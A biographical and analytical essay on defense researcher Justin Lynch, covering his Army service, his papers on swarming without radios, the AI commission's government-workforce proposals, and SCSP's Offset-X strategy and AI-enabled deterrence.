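# Justin Lynch: from Army officer to researcher on AI and US defense policy

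## Army service, Congress and early writing, to 2019

Justin R. Lynch is an American defense policy researcher and former infantry officer. He writes about how armed forces adopt new technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), and how to train the people who will use it. He holds a history degree from the US Military Academy at West Point and a master's in government from Johns Hopkins University. As a civilian, he has worked for the Pentagon, Congress, a federal commission on AI, the White House, a policy non-profit and, most recently, a private defense company. He also served in the National Guard until 2022.

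| Dates | Post | Work |
|---|---|---|
| May 2007 – October 2016 | US Army, active-duty infantry officer | Deployed to Afghanistan and Iraq; led units of up to 130 people |
| October 2016 – September 2022 | North Carolina Army National Guard, infantry officer | Staff work at division level |
| November 2017 – February 2018 | Intern, Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy | Teaching and strategic planning sessions |
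| April 2018 – April 2019 | Clerk, House Armed Services Committee | Helped produce the annual defense bill |
| May 2019 – March 2021 | Director of research and analysis, National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) | Research for a temporary federal commission |
| March – September 2021 | Policy advisor, White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) | AI education and workforce |
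| October 2021 – September 2023 | Senior director for defense, Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) | Research for a non-profit that continued the commission's work |
| After SCSP | Deployment lead at a defense technology company | Also teaches at Georgetown University |

Lynch gives these dates in his CV. The last row comes from Georgetown University's *Justin Lynch* profile, which leaves the company unnamed.

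South Sudan deported a different Justin Lynch, a journalist, in December 2016. He was a 25-year-old freelancer from Saratoga, New York, who had worked there for the Associated Press since July, according to the agency's *AP reporter deported from South Sudan* (2016). The officer joined the Army in 2007, when the journalist was fifteen or sixteen, and was on active duty until October 2016. Bangor Daily News' *UMaine grad working as journalist deported from South Sudan* (2016) reports that the journalist graduated from the University of Maine in 2013. He then earned a journalism degree at Columbia and became a researcher on Sudan, according to C4ADS's *Justin Lynch* profile.

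### Commentary and the Defense Entrepreneurs Forum

Lynch began publishing long before he worked on technology. The earliest article he lists, on information discipline and command, appeared in *Infantry Magazine* in April 2012. He published twelve more by August 2015, on subjects including counterinsurgency, unpredictability as a strategy, scarcity as a cause of war, and Achilles and Odysseus. In *The Counterinsurgency Paradigm Shift*, Lynch (2014) wrote that Iraq and Afghanistan had shown the need for a military able to operate among complicated local populations. Lynch (2017) was still writing about counterinsurgency in *What Do We Really Know About the Anbar Awakening?*, a review of Carter Malkasian's history of the Iraqi tribal revolt against al-Qaeda.

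Lynch seems to have come to technology through the Defense Entrepreneurs Forum, a volunteer network of service members, veterans and civilians who want to change how the Pentagon works. *Why the Defense Entrepreneurs Forum Matters*, by three members of its board (Jacobsen, Finney and Kohlmann, 2013), explained the forum's purpose after its first conference. They drew on the business scholar Clayton Christensen's argument that established firms handle disruptive inventions badly because the early versions are clumsy and existing customers do not want them. In business, a startup then takes over. A country cannot let its defense department go bankrupt and wait for a replacement, so the three officers wanted informal networks outside the chain of command, where junior people could develop ideas and then bring them back in.

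Lynch volunteered there from March 2016, seven months before he left active duty, to July 2019. The network had no formal membership or dues. He chose its project-management tools and coached new authors through drafting and publication. He also spoke at its October 2016 conference in Chicago, which more than 100 people attended, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Promote Virtuous Insurgency*. His subject was stability operations that year, multi-domain battle in the Pacific by June 2018, and Chain Home, Britain's early-warning radar network of the Second World War, in September 2019.

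Lynch's CV and the biographies posted by the Atlantic Council, the Modern War Institute and the Special Competitive Studies Project list his posts but don't explain why he left active duty or turned to technology. None of them indicates that the Forum led to a job. The CV shows two short spells close to the people who make defense policy. As a Pentagon intern, he designed a class on grand strategy and taught it to more than 50 officers. As a clerk in the House, he edited and compiled text for the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defense policy, ran events and did research for the policy staff. In May 2019 he took a director's title at the AI commission, a large step up that no source explains.

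### Swarming without radios

Lynch's writing took a new direction in April 2018, the month he started in Congress, with "Soldier Swarm". The Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, published the paper, which he wrote with Lauren Fish, a research associate at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They considered a war with China or Russia. Either country, they wrote, could keep American ships and aircraft at a distance with missiles and air defenses, which planners call anti-access/area denial, and could jam American communications. The Army's concept for such a war, multi-domain battle, relied on small units to overcome these defenses locally, and those units might have to fight with little or no contact with headquarters.

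Swarming looked like a natural fit. Arquilla and Ronfeldt, the two analysts who developed the idea, defined it as an attack from all directions, with fire or with force. Sean Edwards later divided it into four stages: locate, converge, attack, disperse. An enemy attacked from several sides struggles to decide which way to turn. But scattered units need to know where the enemy is, where their own side is and when to close in, and networked units get this information over radio or data links. Arquilla and Ronfeldt allowed that swarming might work only with networked units. If an enemy jams the network, the units are still small and scattered but can no longer act together.

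Lynch and Fish proposed to do without the network by combining fixed rules with stigmergy. Under the rules, each junior leader would learn a response to each kind of situation and apply it without asking anyone. Stigmergy is a term from biology for coordination through signs in the environment, as when ants follow a chemical trail left by other ants. Soldiers would use sounds, terrain and visual signals such as flares or fluorescent panels to judge the distance, direction and strength of other teams.

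In their example, the "floating box ambush", two soldiers follow three instructions: shoot at an approaching unit, fall back when it returns fire, then come back and shoot again.

1. The first soldier opens fire on an advancing platoon.
2. The platoon fires back and moves toward him, so he retreats.
3. Its advance carries it across the front of the second soldier, who opens fire in turn.
4. The platoon swings round to face the second soldier.
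5. The first soldier, now free of fire, comes back and shoots again. The second retreats, and the cycle repeats.

The two never need to speak or signal to coordinate, because each takes his cue from the actions of the platoon they are fighting.

Lynch and Fish based their case on experience. One of them had watched this technique slow and disorient units in training, and they reported that two soldiers could often divert a whole platoon from its mission and sometimes inflict a significant number of casualties. They didn't give the number of exercises, casualty figures or a comparison with two soldiers fighting in the ordinary way. The technique also depends on the whole platoon turning together. A platoon leader might well defeat it by leaving a squad facing each shooter, and they did not report how often anyone tried this. They recommended only experiments, starting with cheap simulations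 to find workable rules, followed by field trials, perhaps with the Army's Multi-Domain Task Force.

A reader objected in the comments that two people may disrupt a formation, but destroying it takes mass and heavy fire. The reader added that a small cell might destroy a platoon over days or weeks, which is far too slow when armies are fighting each other. Lynch and Fish had conceded much of this in advance. They gave swarming units the narrower role of destroying or disrupting jammers and air or coastal defenses so that conventional units could follow with heavier firepower. That is a reasonable answer for targets such as a radar or a launcher, but it does little to support their looser claim that small swarming units could "potentially destroy larger formations".

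Lynch tried to quantify the idea in a February 2019 sequel for the Modern War Institute, "When the Radios are Jammed, Fight Like Ants". The Army's manual breaks a platoon assault into sixteen steps, in which Lynch counted seven to nine decisions and as many exchanges between leaders and subordinates. He assumed five seconds for each decision and eight for each exchange, for a total of 91 to 117 seconds. A four-man team under swarm rules makes four or five decisions and has two or three exchanges, so it needs 36 to 49 seconds. It can complete the cycle about two and a half times in the time the platoon takes to complete it once.

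The seconds are guesses, but as long as both sides get the same values, the advantage stays between 1.75 to one, if deciding takes nearly all the time, and 3.5 to one, if talking does. The problem is that Lynch compared two different tasks. The platoon spends its time arranging a coordinated assault by several squads, while the team spends its time moving four people. A trial would have to show whether several such teams could carry out an assault together.

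He was more open here about the drawbacks. A swarm cannot quickly call in artillery, change its mission halfway or send in reserves to exploit a success, and would find it very hard to apply the fire-control measures that keep soldiers from shooting their own side. He replied that a conventional unit also loses these abilities once its radios fail. That is true only if there is no other way to send orders, and one commenter suggested telephone wire, messengers and highly directional radio bursts. Lynch's sample rules had teams move toward gunfire within 300 meters, keep 30 meters from friendly forces and, where possible, attack from a different direction than other teams. Another commenter asked what happens when two squads end up on opposite sides of the enemy. The last rule makes this likely, and the squads may well be shooting toward each other. The rules also include no condition for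 ending the fight.

Drones have since changed the conditions of combat. In *Achtung—Swarm!*, Bolen (2025) proposed "swarm maneuver groups" for a battlefield of unmanned combat vehicles. Soldiers who shoot and then withdraw need somewhere to hide, but one writer at War on the Rocks contends that small drones over Ukraine are destroying the protection that cover and concealment used to give.

### Learning, power and dominance

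By the summer of 2019 Lynch was at the AI commission, but he was still writing as a Guard officer and Forum member, mostly about history. *The Three Types of Organizational Learning*, published in The Strategy Bridge that July, distinguishes three questions an army can ask in wartime: how to do better what it is already doing, whether another method would serve the objective better, and whether the objective is worth pursuing. Lynch's example was the German army of the First World War, which answered the first question superbly, with stormtroop tactics, light machine guns and flamethrowers, but hardly asked the other two. As a result, its 1918 offensive took a great deal of ground but achieved none of its larger aims. Lynch wanted American doctrine to require regular answers to all three questions. He drew the scheme from history and from his own observation of units from platoon to division,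 but his single example illustrates the scheme and does not test it.

Two weeks later, in *The Myth of American Military Dominance*, Lynch (2019) asked what evidence supports the common belief that the United States has conventional dominance, which he defined as the ability to defeat any other actor in a conventional fight. Presidents from Clinton to Obama had spoken as if it did. Lynch argued that only performance in war can show dominance, and he reviewed the wars the United States had fought.

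Lynch wrote that American troops tipped the balance in the First World War, but that France, Britain and Russia each bore a heavier burden. In the Second World War, the Soviet Union destroyed the largest part of the German military and also defeated Japan's strongest ground force, in Manchuria. Korea ended in stalemate against an enemy that had only a small, occasional advantage in numbers. Americans remember Vietnam as a frustrating fight against insurgents, so they do not count it against their conventional strength. Lynch heavily discounted the 1991 Gulf War, which seemed to confirm that strength when the United States and its allies, expecting 10,000 to 20,000 casualties, routed the Iraqis. He noted that the coalition was massive and the ground mostly open, while Iraq's army was worn out by its war with Iran, weakened by Saddam Hussein's purges and half-hearted about holding Kuwait.

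He gave no more weight to budgets or training, arguing that spending does not measure skill and that even hard exercises prepare soldiers for a war that someone has to predict. (He put American defense spending at $596 billion against $567 billion for the next seven countries and gave the gap as $19 billion. It is $29 billion, but the error does not affect his argument.) He concluded that the United States is powerful in that it can send large, well-equipped forces anywhere in the world. Dominance would mean being able to count on winning, he argued, and history "does not provide any evidence that it ever existed".

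The distinction is useful, and it supports his warning that a government that takes victory for granted will misjudge both its risks and how seriously others take its threats. His history is less convincing. Those who forecast the Gulf War casualties presumably knew about the desert, the coalition and Iraq's exhaustion, so the far better result is at least some evidence that American forces were stronger than informed people had thought. Lynch also mentioned the Pacific only in a list of theaters, although the United States did most of the fighting at sea against Japan, a first-rank naval power. And since American and Soviet forces never fought the conventional war that both prepared for, nobody knows who would have won. Lynch admitted that such comparisons are uncertain, but that makes "myth" too strong a word for an untested belief. He had held something like that belief himself a year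 earlier, when "Soldier Swarm" opened with the alarm that America could no longer assume a military advantage on land or at sea, "once the bread and butter of US power".

Paul Scharre of CNAS, whose work on drone swarms Lynch and Fish had cited, made a different case in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). He began with that year's war with Iran, in which American forces carried out more than 13,000 strikes and controlled the skies. Yet over 39 days Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones, destroyed or damaged at least eight US aircraft and kept its hold on the Strait of Hormuz. Scharre concluded that American technological dominance is waning because the United States will not have the lead in drones and AI that it once had in stealth and precision weapons.

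Scharre treats the earlier US lead as real, while Lynch doubted that anyone had tested it against a strong opponent. The Iran figures fit Lynch's distinction between power and dominance fairly well, but they are no better a test than the Gulf War was. Iran was much the weaker side, and Lynch had asked about losing a conventional fight, which is different from missing one's war aims. Scharre thinks the United States can remain the leading military if it adapts now. In Lynch's view, the outcome of a war with a major power was uncertain in the past too, and planners should have treated it that way all along.

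## Work on the AI workforce at the national commission and the White House, 2019–2021

Lynch joined the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in May 2019, within months of its start. Congress had created the commission in the defense act for fiscal 2019 to recommend how the United States should develop AI for its security and defense. Its mandate included research funding, data standards, ethics, the risks of military use, and workforce and training. Congress and the executive branch nominated its 15 commissioners. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair.

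The commissioners gave advice as they went because they thought AI was moving too fast for a single report at the end. NSCAI's *Preface* to the final report lists a first report in July 2019, interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020, two quarterly memorandums, and a series of papers on COVID-19. The final report, published in March 2021, had 16 chapters and included draft laws and executive orders ready for use. Schmidt and Work wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that America "is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They wanted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to be ready for AI by 2025, and they called the lack of skilled people the single greatest obstacle. The commission closed in October 2021, and Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) to continue its work.

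The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group critical of the commission, asked the commission for its records and for information about its meetings, and sued in September 2019 when it refused. A federal court ruled that December that the commission had to answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act, and in June 2020 that it had to open its meetings to the public. In its final report, the commission named transparency as one of its two guiding principles. It cited a fair amount of openness, much of it required by law: five public sessions, with about 15 hours of deliberation in all, and more than 2,500 pages of released material.

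Several commissioners also worked for companies that sell computing to the government: Andy Jassy at Amazon, Safra Catz at Oracle, Eric Horvitz at Microsoft and Andrew Moore at Google. These companies gain when agencies adopt more AI. But the commission's workforce advice went partly against contractors' interests, because the commission wanted agencies to develop more of their own technology.

### Lynch's place on the staff

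CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, introduced Lynch at an event in April 2021 as "a Director of Research and Analysis" focused on the AI workforce. He studied how to educate the government's leaders, build its technical staff and expand the country's talent pool. He was not the only director. NSCAI's *Staff List* has 29 names under research and analysis, including Lynch's, without individual titles. Bajraktari acknowledged in *Letter from the Executive Director* that federal agencies had lent the commission some of its staff, both civilian and military.

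The final report's chapter on government talent has no byline. Lynch very likely worked on it, given his subject, but its proposals are the commission's, and outsiders cannot tell which ones he drafted or whether he agreed with them all.

### The commission's plan for technical staff

That chapter, NSCAI's *Technical Talent in Government*, starts with the familiar complaints that government pays less than industry, hires slowly and takes a long time to grant security clearances. But the commission put most of the blame on the work itself. Technologists believed, often correctly, that a government job would not let them do anything meaningful with modern tools. If the commission was right, agencies can compete for talent without matching private salaries.

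The commission cited only thin evidence for this, from discussions in May 2019 between its staff and two Pentagon bodies, the Defense Innovation Board and the Defense Digital Service. The technologists at the Defense Digital Service had already accepted government pay, so they are a poor source on why others turned it down. The commission also compared more than 430,000 open computer science jobs in the United States in 2020 with 71,000 new computer science graduates a year. The gap suggests scarcity, but the first figure counts vacancies at one moment, while the second is a yearly supply that leaves out the many programmers who studied something else.

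The commission rejected the argument that the government should manage only projects and data and pay contractors to do all the development. It reasoned that an agency without its own technical staff eventually cannot judge what contractors are offering and then buys badly. The commission proposed three new institutions instead.

| Proposal | Who would join | Terms | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Corps, one for each department or selected agency | Full-time specialists | The corps runs training, postings and careers | Army Medical Corps |
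| National Reserve Digital Corps | Technologists with other jobs | At least 38 days a year | Military reserves |
| United States Digital Service Academy | Students | A degree, then government service as a civilian | The five military academies |

A Digital Corps would recruit a data scientist, train her, certify her skills and decide when she moved to another post, while the agency would create the post and direct her daily work. The Army manages its medical staff separately because their skills do not fit its ordinary career system, and the commission thought the same was true of software. To keep such people, it also wanted new civil service job categories for software development, software engineering, data science, AI and knowledge management. The armed services would get career fields in software development, data science and AI, each with separate tracks for managers and specialists,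 so that a good programmer could spend a whole career programming. The commission expected this to change what it means to be a soldier or sailor, as aviation once had.

The reserve's 38 days a year match the old National Guard schedule of one weekend a month and two weeks a year, which Lynch knew from his own service. Reservists would teach, advise on projects, help with purchases and sort data. The commission wanted members to commit to five years, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. A working year has about 250 days, so six or seven reservists would together work about as many days as one full-time employee. The commission accepted that reservists could not replace permanent staff.

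Academy students would take a four-year degree, work as interns in agencies and technology companies, and owe five years of civilian service, Federal News Network reported. They would go through the security clearance process while studying, which would remove one of the worst delays in hiring. They would start at GS-7, a junior grade on the federal pay scale. The academy could not have met the commission's deadline for the government to be ready by 2025, because its first class would not have graduated until that year even if it had opened a few months after the final report.

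The commission looked to people already in government for faster results. NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) asked Congress to support training that the services had already begun. It proposed $5 million for the Army's AI and data science program in fiscal 2022 and $6 million a year after that. The Air Force would get $10 million for its Digital University, $10 million to teach programming languages, and $15 million for a joint AI program with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A new naval community college would teach 40,000 people entirely online. These sums are small for what Schmidt and Work considered the government's greatest obstacle, but they covered only existing programs. An academy would presumably have cost far more.

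In its final report, the commission also looked beyond government, calling for a second National Defense Education Act and a strategy to attract highly skilled immigrants, as HSToday, a homeland security news site, reported.

### What Lynch put his name to

Lynch wrote with Mignon Clyburn and José-Marie Griffiths, the commissioners whose work was closest to his subject. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, the chair introduced Clyburn as the commissioner for workforce and ethics and Griffiths as head of the workforce team.

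In *The artificial intelligence investment the government must make*, published in The Hill in July 2020, Clyburn and Lynch put the workforce ahead of every other investment in AI. Most government teams they had met began their projects short of data and computing power, and with limited authority over the systems they needed. Clyburn and Lynch wanted agencies to fix hiring first. Personnel offices struggled to read technical résumés, so they had told world-class experts that they were underqualified or could enter only at GS-5, two grades below the academy's proposed starting grade. Lawyers, contracting officers and personnel staff also needed training in AI, because they write the data-sharing agreements and buy the systems. The government should train some technical experts itself, as it trains doctors and lawyers. Senior leaders, who set goals and allocate money, should take short courses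 and have chances to serve in technology posts on their way up.

That October, *How to Build a Well-Rounded AI Workforce*, published in *National Defense* magazine, explained how a shortage of data or computing power could stem from a shortage of people. Data scientists and software engineers would put an agency's data in order, computer scientists would work out how much computing it needed, and acquisition specialists would know how to buy it. (Lynch lists himself as co-author in his CV, but the article's database entry credits only Griffiths.) This explains the data and computing problems fairly well, but it is less helpful on limited authority, which a senior official has to grant. For that problem, educating leaders probably matters more than hiring.

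Griffiths went further and wrote that almost all problems are fundamentally "people problems". The claim is so broad that it is hard to refute, and it doesn't help an official choose between ten more data scientists and more computing power. The article's more useful idea is that most discussion of AI talent had focused on top engineers, who are only a small part of the workforce required. The commission had developed a broader model of that workforce with the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers. The board took a similar view in *Campaign for an AI Ready Force*, which held that the Pentagon's progress in AI would depend on how well it could build and buy ordinary software.

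By February 2021 Lynch had turned to civilian staff in the Defense Department. Pulzone and Lynch (2021), in *Intellectual Overmatch Is Impossible If We Teach Only Half the Team*, responded to a vision for military education that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had published the previous May. Laura Junor Pulzone directed the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the National Defense University and had been a senior Pentagon personnel official. (The biographical note calls Lynch "Dr.", but his CV lists no doctorate.)

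Pulzone and Lynch objected to the unequal treatment of officers and civilians. Most senior officers spend years in schools, while civilians, who hold much of the department's long-term expertise, usually have to arrange their own education and may stay in one job for decades. Pulzone and Lynch thought this made skills stagnate. They asked leaders to stop disparaging civil servants, pay for continuing education, and reward people who took temporary posts in other agencies or in industry. They also wanted the department to track the results for ten years, measuring how many civilians had technical qualifications, how many could program, and what share took courses or outside posts.

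Measurement was a sensible addition, since the department could not otherwise know whether the investment was working. Pulzone and Lynch blamed poor skills for slow purchasing and weak support to troops, but their figures all describe the staff, so the department could improve every one of them and still buy equipment as slowly as before. They did not compare offices with better and worse trained staff. The institute has continued to publish on the subject. In September 2026, Elise Annett and James Giordano wrote in INSS's *Research and Commentary* series that a new national strategy for security science recognizes people as the vital factor in technological supremacy.

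### What a junior leader would learn

The clearest account of the training itself is *Your Laptop Does More Than PowerPoint* (Lynch and Mann, 2021), published by the Modern War Institute in November 2021, after Lynch had left government. It is about computational thinking, which means breaking a problem into parts and working out which of them a computer can do. Alexander Mann was a graduate student who had contributed to the commission's recommendations.

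Lynch and Mann imagined a unit that trains with an electronic warfare system, such as a jammer, and wants to know when it will work. Units normally write down what they learned in a memo or a set of slides. Few people read these, new commanders cut them from the standing instructions, and by the next exercise most of the participants have left. Lynch and Mann suggested using a spreadsheet instead. If four conditions affect the jammer and each can take three values, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. The unit enters a probability of success for each combination, and a later user selects the conditions and reads the probability.

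A Bayesian version would start from the unit's estimate and revise it as results came in. Suppose the soldiers think the jammer works 70 percent of the time in certain conditions, and they count that belief as seven successes in ten trials. If the jammer then works only once in five uses, the spreadsheet has eight successes in 15 trials, and the estimate drops to 53 percent. If every unit with the same jammer fed results into the same model, each would learn from all the others' results.

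The commission had recommended five topics for the education of junior leaders. A lieutenant in charge of this jammer would need them as follows:

1. **Problem curation**, or finding the cause of a problem. The lieutenant sees that the aim is to pass on experience to people who were not there, and that a better memo may not do it.
2. **The AI lifecycle**, the stages of developing and deploying an AI application. He learns to invest in the dull preparatory work and not to expect to add AI to a finished system.
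3. **Data collection and management.** His soldiers record the conditions and the result every time they use the jammer.
4. **Probabilistic reasoning and data visualization.** He understands that at 53 percent the jammer will fail almost half the time.
5. **Data-informed decision-making.** He uses the estimate, along with his knowledge of the equipment and the plan, to decide whether to rely on the jammer.

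None of this requires programming. Lynch and Mann thought basic Excel skills and some YouTube tutorials would be enough to build the model.

The example shows well why an infantry or signals officer might need statistics, but it has problems as a plan for jammers. Lynch and Mann wrote that filling in 81 cases is no more work than writing a thorough memo, but a memo can cover dozens of cases with one sentence, such as a warning that the jammer fails behind hills. The exercises are also infrequent, so one unit would get no new results for most of the 81 cases. Pooling data across the force would help, but not if the enemy changed radios, because the model would keep averaging in successes against the old equipment. Lynch and Mann did say that the model improves only while the conditions have the same effects, and that someone must validate it regularly. The first requirement is hard to meet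 in electronic warfare, because each side tries to defeat the other's methods.

Lynch had discussed the same subject in May 2021 on *Eye on A.I.*, a podcast hosted by the former *New York Times* journalist Craig Smith. He appeared with two members of the commission's staff, Navy captain Lance Lantier and Shaantam Chawla. They talked about the training everyone from commanders to infantry soldiers would need, and how AI might change the military's idea of itself.

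The Pentagon had started with a narrower group. Its 2020 education strategy directed new money to senior leaders and to the teams of managers and developers who deliver AI systems, because the department said it could not responsibly train so large a workforce at once. The pilot began in October 2020 with 84 staff who handled acquisitions and requirements. This approach fits what Clyburn and Lynch had written about leaders and support staff, but it leaves out the lieutenant with the jammer, whose data Lynch and Mann thought the whole system would eventually depend on.

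### The White House and the fate of the proposals

From March to September 2021, Lynch was a policy advisor at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the President. By his own account, he did research and developed national policy recommendations on AI education and the AI workforce. He also took part in interagency working groups, policy reviews, public engagement and checks on whether agencies were carrying out existing policy. The job widened his focus from the defense workforce to the national workforce. His CV lists no publications from April to October 2021, and the effect of his advice is unknown.

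The dates overlap with his earlier job. Lynch says he left the commission in March 2021, but CSET still presented him as commission staff on April 14, as did Eye on A.I. on May 12. The organizers may have used an old title, or the podcast may have been recorded earlier. He may also have kept some role at the commission, which was still promoting its recommendations.

Congress had adopted some of the commission's proposals before the final report, in the defense act for fiscal 2021. By December 2024, Congress and the executive branch had carried out about a fifth of the commission's recommendations across all subjects. Work on the digital academy moved slowly. On October 13, 2021, twelve days after the commission closed, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, brought together federal technology chiefs, academics and non-profit representatives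 to discuss what such an academy should look like.

GAO reported in fiscal 2024 that the Pentagon had also not finished the more basic step of defining and identifying its AI workforce, and that its plans on the subject were not fully consistent. Until the Pentagon finishes that step, it cannot measure the shortage or produce the figures that Pulzone and Lynch wanted it to track.

The armed services have made some progress toward specialist roles. In DVIDS's *Boots n Bytes* (2026), an Army podcast recorded in May, two soldiers discussed the emerging roles of "operational data teams" and the 49B military specialty in the Army's use of AI. A separate specialty like 49B looks close to the career fields the commission proposed five years earlier.

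## Military strategy at the Special Competitive Studies Project, 2021–2023

Lynch became senior director for defense at the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) in October 2021, the month it started. Schmidt announced the project four days after the AI commission closed, and much of the commission's staff moved to it. The commission's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, became SCSP's chief executive, and its vice chair, Robert Work, became an adviser. SCSP followed the model of the Rockefeller Special Studies Project, which Henry Kissinger led in the 1950s. It had a wider remit than the commission, adding other technologies, the economy and society to AI and security.

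SCSP is a private foundation under the Schmidt family's foundation, so it is not covered by the open-records and open-meetings laws that a court had applied to the commission. Schmidt has invested in AI startups, and such companies stand to gain if the Pentagon follows SCSP's advice to use more commercial technology. While at SCSP, Lynch was also a term member of the Council on Foreign Relations and a nonresident fellow at the Modern War Institute, according to his SCSP biography.

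### Why SCSP wanted a new offset strategy

An offset strategy is a long-term plan to cancel an opponent's military advantage, such as greater numbers, by means the opponent cannot easily copy. Lynch and his colleague Jung-Ju Lee explained the history of American offset strategies in a 2023 article for Breaking Defense. At the start of the Cold War, the Soviet Union had far larger conventional forces in Europe than the Western allies. The United States responded with the first offset, nuclear weapons. It kept bombers in the air at all times and trusted junior officers to man missile silos. During the Vietnam War, the Soviets caught up in nuclear weapons, and their lead over NATO in conventional forces grew to three to one. The second offset was precision-guided weapons, along with the concepts and training to use them.

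As deputy secretary of defense, Robert Work promoted a third offset strategy to shift the Pentagon's focus from counterterrorism to competition with great powers. Lynch and Lee conceded that it had not yet had the impact of the first two.

Lynch and Lee were more confident about the second, which they wrote had "undoubtedly helped keep peace" in Europe by leaving the Soviet Union without a route to victory. But in his 2019 essay on dominance, Lynch had argued that only performance in war can show such superiority, and NATO and the Soviet Union never fought. Soviet leaders may well have feared precision weapons, but they also faced nuclear weapons and a failing economy. Lynch and Lee gave no evidence of how much each of these contributed to the peace.

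They argued that the United States needed another approach to China because China had studied how American forces fight. After the 1991 Gulf War, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) concluded that those forces depend on efficient central command, networked sensors and precision weapons. It developed a concept called system destruction warfare, which uses jamming, cyberattacks and missiles to break the links between command, sensors and weapons. New technology also spreads faster than before, through theft and open publication. It goes out of date within a few years, so a single invention would not give the United States a lasting lead.

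Geography makes the problem worse. In *Offset-X*, Lynch, Lee and colleagues (2023) pointed out that in 1991 American forces could gather in safe bases before they attacked. In a war over Taiwan, China would fight close to home, with missiles that can reach American bases across the region. American forces would have to use decisive force within days and attack the most important parts of the Chinese military before the US Air Force controlled the sky.

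### What Offset-X would change in practice

SCSP first set out its military plan in 2022, in *The Future of Conflict and the New Requirements of Defense*. The plan had ten initiatives, including efforts to get information past Chinese censors, disrupt Chinese command systems, counter enemy autonomous weapons and work more closely with allies. The May 2023 report, with Lynch as the first of seven authors, turned the ten initiatives into proposals for equipment, training and organization. Four of the initiatives make up most of the plan.

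Distributed, network-based operations would replace large formations with many small ones. They are "network-based" because each unit makes its own decisions and coordinates with its neighbors, even when its connection to headquarters comes and goes. Lynch and colleagues wanted the services to form joint units that carry their own sensors, supplies and weapons, and can destroy Chinese ships and aircraft. In exercises, the services would interrupt communications and reward leaders who acted without waiting for orders. China would have to find many small targets, and destroying one would not stop the others. "Soldier Swarm" addressed the same problem, but with less capable equipment and with fixed rules instead of the leader's own judgment.

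Supplying these units may be harder than commanding them. Armies concentrate supplies in large depots because deliveries to scattered forces are difficult to plan, and the distances in the Pacific make them harder. Lynch and colleagues suggested low-profile robot boats, portable hydrogen generators and 3D printing of metal parts. These might make supply easier, but units that fire anti-ship missiles will still need more missiles delivered.

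Human–machine teaming means combining people and AI-enabled or autonomous machines so that each does the parts of a task it does better. Lynch and colleagues wanted units to have software to help them make decisions by 2025, and wanted human–machine teams in every rotation at the main training centers, including on the enemy side. They proposed competitions between uncrewed and traditional systems, like the simulated dogfights in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, pitted AI agents against an F-16 pilot. Regional commands could keep any money they saved. New recruits and officers would study the five topics that the AI commission had recommended for junior leaders. The report also cites Lynch's spreadsheet article with Mann in support of simple tools that units could build themselves.

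Software advantage depends on how quickly a force can write, field and update its programs. Lynch and colleagues cited Starlink, the satellite internet service, which got past Russian jamming with an upgrade. The Pentagon was much slower, partly because software needs a security approval called an authorization to operate before it can run on a military network. They proposed that one Pentagon agency grant approvals that any other agency could adopt immediately, with lighter requirements for less sensitive programs. They also proposed that combat units write some of their own software and that the services create careers for developers, as the AI commission had also recommended.

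Faster approval is riskier, because a flaw that one agency misses would reach every agency that adopts its decision. Lynch and colleagues also acknowledged that writing software troops can responsibly use in operations requires deep expertise. Few infantry units have that expertise, so soldiers in most of them would probably do better to report problems to professional developers than to write the code themselves.

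Resilience means the force can still see, communicate, attack and resupply after China has hit its networks. The military would buy spare links and large numbers of cheap sensors, and harden what it already has against cyberattack. In Breaking Defense, Lynch and Lee gave the example of a drone with adaptive communications. If an enemy jams its link, the drone reroutes its signal by the next best path, through a satellite, a ship or another drone, without waiting for an operator. Resilience also depends on civilian systems at home. SCSP counted 649 reported ransomware attacks on critical infrastructure organizations in 2021.

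Their other example was the collaborative combat aircraft, a drone that flies with piloted fighters. Lynch and Lee wanted a cheap version soon, with software updates to improve it later. Updates can improve an aircraft's tactics or its use of its sensors, but they cannot add much range, which matters over the Pacific.

Cheap machines are also useful only if factories can replace them. Lynch and colleagues cited an estimate that about 90 percent of the drones used in Ukraine were lost, and that quadcopters lasted three flights on average. At that rate, an army that makes 3,000 quadcopter flights a day needs 1,000 new quadcopters daily. In 2022, SCSP had already criticized American war plans for starting from existing stocks without accounting for how fast industry could replace them.

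### Deterrence by finding and naming the aggressor

A country can also discourage an attack by ensuring the attacker cannot hide. Lynch and Emma Morrison wrote about this idea in "Deterrence Through AI-Enabled Detection and Attribution" (2023), which the Kissinger Center at Johns Hopkins University published in a series that SCSP supports. An attacker who expects to stay anonymous, or to finish before anyone understands what is happening, has little reason to fear punishment. A victim that can detect the attack and identify the attacker sooner has more time to respond and a better case to present to its allies.

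Lynch and Morrison discussed AI's role in deterrence in *Innovations in Deterrence through AI, with Emma Morrison and Justin Lynch*, an episode of Mema, Lamont and Young Diogenes's podcast *Age of AI*. They talked about how AI could help analysts understand important events, attribute actions and give leaders information they can use, and whether it might make it harder for a country to signal credibly or read its opponents' intentions.

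Suppose a government finds hostile software in its power grid. For deterrence to work, several things have to happen in turn:

1. Sensors or analysts notice the intrusion.
2. Analysts identify who is responsible.
3. Political leaders trust the finding.
4. They impose a cost on the culprit.
5. The next would-be attacker expects the same treatment and holds back.

AI helps mostly with the first two steps. If analysts identify half of all attackers and the government punishes one in five of those, an attacker has a 10 percent chance of being punished. If AI raises the share identified to 90 percent, that chance rises to only 18 percent. Punishing three in five, with no improvement in identification, would raise it to 30 percent.

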